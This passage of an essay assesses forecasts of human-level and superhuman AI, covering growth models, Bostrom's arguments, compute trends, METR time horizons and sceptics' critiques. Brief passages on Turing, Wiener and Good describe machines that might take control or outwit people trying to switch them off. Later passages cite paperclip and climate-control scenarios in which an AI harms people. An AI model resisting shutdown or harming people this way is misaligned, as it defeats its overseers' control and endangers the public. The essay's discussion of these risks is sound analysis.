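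This feedback has not been obvious lately. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. This may be partly because people no longer have more children as they get richer, so the number of workers and inventors doesn't rise with output. AI could change this if machines could do people's work, because companies would use their output to build more machines, which would produce more output. The organisation says that standard models usually predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour well enough.

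The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these models depend on "knife-edge" conditions. If doubling the number of machines, including the AI workers, multiplies output by 2.1, growth keeps accelerating, but if it multiplies output by only 1.9, each round of investment brings a smaller percentage gain and growth slows. Nobody knows which number would apply to an economy run by AI.

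The models also make impossible predictions. In Roodman's best fit to the past 12,000 years, output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar calculation for the world's population and got Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. The population has not followed that path, since its growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

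Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He thinks the models become inaccurate at such extremes but still show that long-run growth is unstable and could explode or collapse. In one of his simulations, the economy takes off, uses up its natural resources and crashes. His main model fits the Industrial Revolution badly. When it was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell in about the top 5 percent of its simulated outcomes.

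These objections seriously weaken the two-week figure, but they weaken Bostrom's modest use of the pattern much less. Garfinkel himself says that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a natural estimate of the chance of at least one more jump is above 50 percent. Christiano thinks the record supports only "maybe, maybe not", but that even this is a large change from assuming growth will stay as it is.

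A new growth mode wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Farming and industry spread through many societies, and no single inventor took over the world, although the first countries to industrialise did conquer much of it. Hanson, whose figures Bostrom uses, doubts that one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) quotes Hanson's argument that intelligence consists of many separate skills and there is "no one place to improve it".

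Speed could be a danger in itself, though. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times during a year-long government inquiry, and the findings would be out of date by the time they were reported.

### What Bostrom makes of failed predictions and AI winters

In the 1940s people often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and Bostrom says that the expected date has since receded by a year every year. He thinks twenty years appeals to forecasters because it is short enough to interest people and long enough to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career, so a wrong prediction would do little harm to their reputation.

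If this explains the forecasts, neither the forecasts nor their failure is good evidence about how hard AI is. The pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but their mistakes don't show that AI is impossible or still a long way off.

That is a good reply to someone who says AI is impossible because people have predicted it before. But we would be foolish to rely on the walker's fourth estimate. Bostrom seems to agree, since he also distrusts the experts of his own time. In the surveys he reports, the median expert gave only a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2075, and Bostrom thought this was too low.

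He explains the AI winters in a similar way. The early programs searched through possibilities and ran into the combinatorial explosion, as Lighthill had argued. Researchers also had little data, slow computers and poor ways of handling uncertainty. Later, expert systems were expensive to build and update. Neural networks avoided some of these problems because they could learn from examples.

On this account, each winter came from an obstacle that researchers later overcame, at least partly. Haigh's argument that the first winter never happened hardly affects it, because Bostrom's argument depends only on the obstacles and the later progress. The weakness is that an enthusiast for expert systems could have told much the same story in 1983, saying that general search had failed and that specialists' knowledge was the missing piece. We can tell which methods were real solutions only after seeing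 how far they go.

Bostrom has better support for his claim that researchers both overestimate and underestimate how hard problems are. Many thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence, but a specialised program was enough. Recognising objects, which people do without effort, turned out to be hard to automate. He suggests that general reasoning might also have a surprisingly simple solution, though he admits that problems more often turn out harder than they look.

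He also repeats a common view that a machine that understood language as well as an adult would be able to do everything else people can do, or be close to it. This may turn out to be another misjudgement, because today's chatbots are fluent in many languages but their other abilities are still uneven.

Bostrom claims that AI will probably pass the human level soon after reaching it, like a train rushing straight through "Humanville Station". He gives little support for this claim in this chapter and leaves the reasons for later ones. The experts he cites were less sure, with a combined estimate of a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

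### Whether the pioneers ignored the danger

Bostrom says that most AI pioneers did not consider the possibility of machines more intelligent than people and gave no serious thought to safety. Three famous people are exceptions.

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

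Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised the problem of control in a 1959 speech, published the next year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He warned that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, faster than the programmers can follow. He argued that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Newspapers covered his views, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a cutting headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

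I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, said more about the risk than his well-known remark about a "docile" machine. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes an earlier passage in which Good says that intelligent machines might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving people. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good proposed an association in 1970 to study the consequences of such machines. He thought switching off the power might not work because the machine could outwit the people trying to do it, so they would have to pay attention to what it wanted.

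None of the three ran a leading AI laboratory. Turing died two years before the Dartmouth workshop, and McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with Wiener. Bostrom's use of "mostly" therefore makes his claim somewhat easier to defend, and he is probably right that the people who built the field did very little about safety.

He is less convincing when he says that they failed to imagine anything beyond the human level. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote about self-improving machines in 1955, and scientists told Lighthill in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. If they imagined such machines and still ignored the danger, their neglect is harder to excuse.

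This neglect may have been reasonable, however. The computers of 1956 were no threat to anyone, and researchers could not have tested safety methods on machines that didn't exist. But Good didn't need a powerful computer to see that an off switch might fail, so some of the thinking could have started much earlier.

The charge of neglect was also stronger in 2014 than it is now. Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished the view that people could keep ignoring the risks of superintelligence. Since then, companies have set up safety teams and more than 50,000 people have signed a call for a ban. People now disagree mainly about whether these efforts are adequate. One reason to doubt it is that OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence team after about a year.

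### Rutherford, Szilard and the Wright brothers

Other writers appeal to the history of technology outside AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's favourite example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) uses this story to argue against experts who say that superintelligence is impossible or centuries away.

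The one-day gap is a little misleading because Szilard had only an idea, not a working machine. He did not yet know which element would work. Physicists did not discover that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Rutherford was still badly wrong, but the first reactor came nine years after the idea, and the first bomb nearly twelve years after it.

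In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) adds two cases in which even the inventors were wrong. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky thinks that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

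Yudkowsky's title comes from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argues that no such signal will ever come for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute the evidence. Anyone who plans to start work on safety when the danger becomes obvious may wait too long.

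Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the same three cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. He concludes that eminent scientists' denials are a reason to doubt a technology, but that their record isn't good enough to bet our lives on. Yudkowsky and Soares were still drawing lessons from one of these cases, the Wright brothers, in their 2025 book.

These writers clearly chose the cases because they fit. No one tells stories about experts who correctly said that something was fifty years away. Suppose a technology arrived in January 1950, and an expert had said every January from 1900 to 1949 that it was decades away. Only two of those fifty statements came within two years of its arrival. A writer who collected only those two would make it look as if the expert saying "decades away" was a sign that the technology was about to appear.

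Yudkowsky and Ord both see this problem. Yudkowsky points out that people also said powered flight was decades away at times when they happened to be right. Ord says that inventions often arrive much later than people expect, or never, and that his point is only that they can arrive early. A few cases are enough to show that, but not to show how often it happens or that AI will arrive soon. Yudkowsky's argument also counts against confidence that AGI is near, since he doubts that anyone can reliably date such developments more than a year or two ahead.

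Another of Russell's arguments doesn't depend on the date. Time's *Stuart Russell* recounts his story of an alien civilisation that emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying humanity is out of the office. The story works well against people who expect superintelligence in a few decades and see no need to prepare. It has less force against those who doubt that superintelligence will ever come, because everyone in the story knows the aliens are coming.

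The comparison with nuclear physics is also less useful because physicists could measure how close they were to a chain reaction. Once Szilard had his idea, they knew to look for an element that released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, and they could count the neutrons. AI researchers have no agreed quantity of this kind, although many think computing power comes close.

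## The case for concern from trends in computing and performance

Many AI researchers treat computing power as the main driver of AI progress. On this view, programs improved when researchers had faster machines and stalled when they did not. New ideas and funding mattered mainly because they let people use more computation. The AI winters would then be poor evidence about the future, because researchers had much slower machines then than they do now. Anyone who could estimate how much computation human thought requires could also estimate roughly when machines would have that much.

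### Thirty years at one million instructions a second

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those running AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Budgets had shrunk and more research groups were sharing them, so laboratories kept buying cheaper machines. A computer of roughly this speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. After that, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

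Chess is Moravec's best evidence. Companies such as IBM lent chess programmers their most powerful machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. So progress did not stall for decades in the one part of AI that kept its fast computers. But chess benefits unusually from fast computers, because a program can play better by examining more moves, without understanding anything new. Moravec's explanation is also partly about funding, since other AI researchers used slow machines because they could not afford better ones.

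Moravec then estimated how fast a computer must be to match the human brain. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. The estimate assumes that programmers can copy the rest of the brain as efficiently as they copy the retina, which is one of the parts they understand best.

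Bostrom's 1998 paper used Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second as its lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about learning in the brain for programmers to imitate it.

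This was his case for superhuman AI by about 2033. It also gave him a simple explanation for the AI winters. The computers of the 1970s had about as much power as an insect's brain, so AI could not have succeeded then, whatever the programmers did.

The hardware arrived on time, with IBM's Blue Gene/L reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005. In a postscript that month, however, Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. If the lower estimate of the computing power needed was right, a fast enough machine existed in 2005, but people did not know how to program it. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

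### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. His argument does not depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power.

Available computing power hardly changes over the few years of a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and programs that can use more of it, through search or learning, overtake those built on human knowledge, which are often too complicated to benefit.

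Sutton gives four examples. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s DARPA competition, statistical speech recognisers beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes. The same reasoning would explain why expert systems, which consisted largely of specialists' knowledge, did not last.

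Sutton chose these cases with hindsight, and two of them are games with exact rules, in which a program can practise indefinitely. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks still use a few human ideas, such as convolution (looking for the same pattern in every part of a picture). Faster search doesn't overcome the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. Learning avoided this problem in Go, but people had to invent the learning methods first. Computing power is therefore a better explanation of when AI's methods began to work than of where they came from.

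### Ten times a year

Newer versions of the argument use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three factors to estimate that it grows tenfold a year.

| Factor | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | About 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | About 9,500 times |
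| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | About 59,000 times |
| All three | 11.25 times, rounded down to 10 | 10 billion times, at the rounded rate |

The first trend has lasted about sixty years and the other two about ten. Because of the third, developers need two-thirds less computation each year to get the same performance. Researchers have tracked this, for example, by measuring how much computation it takes to match AlexNet's 2012 result in recognising images.

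Effective compute has grown because of cheaper hardware, funding, and a third factor that is mostly ideas. Cheaper hardware, the factor that Moravec and Bostrom relied on, is now the smallest of the three. The growth is impressive, but it is not evidence that computing power matters more than funding or ideas, because both contribute to it.

If the trend continued for ten years, companies could run 10 billion copies of an AI model for every copy they can run today. Small errors in the estimated yearly rate would greatly change that total. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as one newer estimate suggests, instead of threefold, the overall yearly rate would double and the ten-year total would be about 1,000 times larger.

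Investment cannot keep growing this fast. If companies spent $100 billion on AI hardware this year and 2.5 times more each following year, they would be spending over $950 trillion a year after a decade, several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues reply that the other two factors would still cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least three quarters every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if models never became more capable, almost anyone could then afford work that only the largest companies can pay for now. That could be dangerous even without superintelligence, because the work includes finding security flaws in widely used software.

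Hardware will also stop improving at some point. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that Moore's law, the rule that computing speed doubles about every 18 months, could not be relied on for more than about fifteen years. Moravec was more confident, because engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were near their limits, and progress had then sped up. Those false alarms are a good reason not to trust later warnings too much, but hardware still has physical limits.

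### What more computing power buys

A tenfold increase in computing power need not make a system ten times as capable. As a rough check, Moravec's chess figures show exponential growth in computation producing steady growth in playing strength. Between 1956 and 1997, the number of move sequences that chess programs considered grew by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, and the programs' rating rose by about 1,900 points. Even if the whole gain came from hardware, each doubling added only about 80 points, enough to score roughly 61 percent against the previous version.

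That was still enough to beat the world champion. Diminishing returns increase the resources needed to reach the human level, but they don't make it impossible. Genewein and colleagues think that abilities in general might grow linearly with time, exponentially or anything in between, and that nobody can say which. Researchers can often predict a model's performance from the amount of computation used, but only over a limited range, and sometimes the predictions fail.

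The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection: research gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries. In the chip industry, for example, Bostrom reports that by the late 1990s a new chip took about 400 engineers and a factory could cost over $2 billion, and that these figures had been rising for years. If each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms took 1.5 times as much research as the last, it would also take a fixed number of researchers 1.5 times as long, so progress would steadily slow.

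People usually reply that AI systems will do more of the research. If the supply of AI systems doing research grew fourfold every year, it could easily outpace a difficulty that grew by half with each doubling. But this argument holds only if those systems can do the parts of research that slow people down.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that faster growth in the company's training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. This counts against the simplest version of the computing argument, although running the AI assistants also takes a great deal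 of computing power.

Ramez Naam is less impressed by Anthropic's acceleration, noting in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of it came from catching up with rivals. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Acceleration driven by spending would be hard to sustain, since a company can't raise its spending faster and faster for long.

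### METR's time horizons

METR also produces the best-known measure of what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and usually sets each task's length by averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If a model succeeds at 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is two hours, the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time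 horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Between 2 and 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
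| Claude Mythos Preview | Added by METR in May 2026 | About 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, or every 130.8 days counting only models since 2023. A full working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach that horizon in about two and a half years at the faster rate and in under four years at the slower rate.

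Forecasts based on this trend have sometimes been too cautious. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited a January forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out since January with more than twice its predecessor's horizon, and the forecast already seemed much too low.

The individual figures are very uncertain. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable. It had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) guessed that correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the leading models' horizons by 30 percent, but it could not rule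 out a reduction of 60 percent or none at all.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Some of these changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time, and this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

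Critics also object to what METR measures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that success half the time is a low bar, especially when reliability is these systems' main problem. At 80 percent success, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours. METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent trends have very similar slopes, so systems should become reliable at tasks of a given length some time after they first succeed at half of them. That inference is reasonable for 80 percent, but METR has too few tasks to check it at 99 percent.

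Most of the tasks involve software, where models are strongest. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because the models process images poorly. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR scores them automatically, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. Witkin also criticizes the sample of human testers as small and biased.

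Companies' records of their own work suggest that this tidiness matters. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time at real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's measure gives times 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. But agents improved quickly on harder tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, their estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

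METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. One new task was to design tests that METR could use on other models. METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research idea is good.

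### ARC-AGI-3

A test that is nearly impossible for AI models can become nearly useless for measuring them in less than a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It follows François Chollet's idea that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

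This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems can only repeat what they have learned from training data. But the score also depends on the software around the model, and changing that software raised the same model's score by almost 30 percentage points. Marcus similarly credits much of the recent progress in METR's results to added tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and less of it to larger models. This distinction matters for predicting abilities from computing power, but it matters less for risk, because people will use the models with the tools.

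A score of 100 percent also leaves no room for improvement, so ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much better the next model is.

### Trends beyond the human level

The same difficulty affects any test that uses people as the standard. METR can measure a task's length only if someone has completed it or can guess how long it would take, and an unsolved problem has no human completion time. A trend in such scores can support a forecast that machines will match people at the tasks in the test. To forecast superintelligence, a forecaster has to extend the trend to levels of ability for which nobody has any data.

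Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which comes to about 400 million hours of work if there are 20,000 of them. That is nearly 25 doublings above 16 hours, while GPT-3.5 and Claude Mythos Preview are only 11 doublings apart. It's also doubtful whether this standard belongs on the same scale as METR's task lengths, because METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of what 20,000 people do consists of separate problems.

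Chess does not have this limitation, because programs can play each other. Their ratings kept rising after they passed the best human, so the human level was not a natural stopping point. Mathematics may be similar now that computers can check proofs. There is no comparable record in politics or business strategy, where people have to judge the results and may wait years for them.

Hardware trends support Bostrom's 1998 argument that faster processors would make a human-level AI think faster even if nobody improved its software. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, the AI would think about 1,000 times faster after fifteen years. Its owners could also copy it and give every copy a skill that one of them had learned. These advantages could produce what Bostrom later called speed and collective superintelligence. Whether they would also lead to a mind of higher quality depends on how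 hard it is to work out how to build one, which we can't infer from trends in computing power.

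## The case that past failures call for doubt

Sceptics can accept that computers have become much faster and that AI systems keep scoring higher on tests. They doubt that anyone can tell from this progress how close machines are to human-level intelligence, because leading researchers have confidently made that judgement since the 1950s and have repeatedly been wrong.

### Promises from the 1950s and 1960s

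In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, the actual perceptron only learned to sort images into two categories.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in a paper the same year that a computer would, within ten years, be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late.

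In 1960 Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. According to Communications of the ACM, he expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He thought more people would then work as "mahouts" (elephant drivers) and "wheelbarrow pushers", and fewer as scientists and executives. In 1985, 25 years later, the most successful AI programs were expert systems such as XCON, which checked orders for computer parts.

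Other early AI researchers made predictions like Simon's. In 1961 Claude Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, said he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

Haigh agrees that everyone in computing exaggerated at the time, but points out that the optimistic forecasts about graphics, databases and communication by computer were eventually exceeded, whereas the methods of early AI never delivered what Simon had promised. This suggests that general intelligence is especially hard to forecast. The comparison does depend on how long we give a forecast to come true, since some of the old promises about AI have now come true too, including the one about theorems.

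### How promises bring money and then a backlash

Garvey explains why researchers kept making such promises. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that Simon and Newell's predictions were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away. People who warn about superintelligence often give the same reason today.

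The predictions helped win ARPA funding, but they also helped cause alarm. The US Department of Labor listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on the effects of automation, and President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the main domestic challenge of the decade. These fears faded in the late 1960s, when it became clear that the predicted machines were not coming, and ARPA then cut its funding.

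In Garvey's account, the fear of Japan in the 1980s started the cycle again. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, remarked in 1983 that Japan's supposedly alarming goals were ones American researchers had described as nearly achieved 25 years before. Someone at a conference on DARPA's billion-dollar response said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

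This is a good reason to distrust dates from people who are raising funds. It doesn't fully explain the backlash, since Congress also restricted what ARPA could pay for, whether or not researchers had kept their promises.

Recent promises have not been much more reliable. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of 914 AI companies, examined 239 public promises that named a target year and found that only about 10 percent came true on time. Of the 95 promises about self-driving cars, 6 came true. Without these, the share kept on time would still be about 12 to 17 percent. The median unkept promise has now taken 3.7 times as long as its maker said it would, so a typical two-year promise would be more than seven years old. The analysts may have found bold promises more easily than cautious ones, which would make the record look worse than it is.

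### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought researchers were wrong to treat any improvement in a program as progress towards true AI. He called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

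A method can improve steadily and still be unable to reach its goal. A monkey that climbed a taller tree every year would get higher each time, but it would never reach the moon that way. The techniques in Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for example, worked on its simulated blocks but not beyond them.

The fallacy is treating an early success as proof. It can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how often dead ends produce the same success. Suppose we give a method a 20 percent chance of leading to human-level AI, and methods that do lead there pass an early test 90 percent of the time. A pass should raise our estimate to only about 27 percent if dead ends pass the test 60 percent of the time, but to about 69 percent if they pass it 10 percent of the time.

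Chess turned out to be a test that a program could pass without leading to broader progress in AI. One magazine said people had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, but it led to better chess programs and not much else. Mitchell gives this example alongside GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". That description now looks fairly accurate, because large networks trained on text went on to write programs and prove theorems. Dreyfus's argument applied equally to both systems, so no one in 2021 could have used it to tell which of them was a step toward general intelligence.

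### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four mistakes that lead to overconfidence about AI, starting with the first-step fallacy.

The second is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. Moravec observed that the reverse is often true. Computers can play draughts like an adult but can't easily see and move like a one-year-old, probably because these abilities evolved over a very long time and people are unaware of how much work their brains do. When researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, Gary Marcus answered that charades would be harder for a machine, because it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

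The third is the "wishful mnemonic", a term Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did. Mitchell applies the same idea to the names of tests. By 2021 machines had beaten people on tests of "reading comprehension", often by learning statistical shortcuts to the answers, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than humans. Trump's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" is an extreme case of the same mistake.

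The fourth is to think that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton once suggested that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections, as in the brain, and that hardware engineers would supply them. Mitchell replies that much human thought depends on having a body, and that even abstract ideas draw on physical experience.

Mitchell uses this fourth point against arguments about risk. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth's resources into paperclips, and Stuart Russell imagined a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by eliminating people. She objects that both machines are brilliant but lack basic common sense, whereas in people, intelligence seems tightly connected with emotions, common sense and a sense of self. But her evidence comes from humans, and machines may be built differently. The machines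 in these stories could also have common sense and, like a con artist, know what people want without caring about it.

AI systems have overtaken several of Mitchell's examples since 2021:

| Example | Mitchell in 2021 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation | Among the hardest tasks for machines | Overtaken; chatbots do it in many languages |
| Reading | Good scores on tests, without the general skill | Mostly overtaken; models answer questions about unfamiliar documents, with some mistakes |
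| Applying knowledge to new situations | An open problem | Partly overtaken; GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup |
| Self-driving cars | None of the promises for 2020 had come true | Partly overtaken; driverless taxis work in some cities, years late |
| Charades | Far beyond any AI | Partly at most; a model may guess the answer but has no body to act with |
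| Housekeeping robots | Much harder than expected | Not overtaken; no robot seems able to run an ordinary home unaided |

Most of the example tasks that machines can now do involve language, and most of those they still can't do involve a body. Mitchell's warning about the second fallacy, that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, therefore still holds for physical skills, but conversation was easier for machines than it seemed. Her warning about the fourth, that intelligence may depend on having a body, looks weaker, because models that have never had one now do original mathematics. The abilities that worry people most, such as breaking into computers, don't require a body either.

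Lists of things that AI can't do go out of date quickly. An article in The Conversation, warning that AI had been through all this before, said that ChatGPT struggled with idioms and sarcasm. It also said that a vision system shown a school bus lying on its side would confidently call it a snowplough 97 percent of the time. Today's leading chatbots handle ordinary idioms well. Mitchell's general point that people are bad at judging which tasks are hard for machines is a stronger basis for scepticism, but it doesn't support any particular list of things AI can't do.

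### The argument from slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for doubt that would apply even if AI's abilities kept growing. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest stage.

Their main example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric motors did little for factories' productivity. Owners had often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and left everything else alone. The big gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers, which no improvement in the motor could have done for them.

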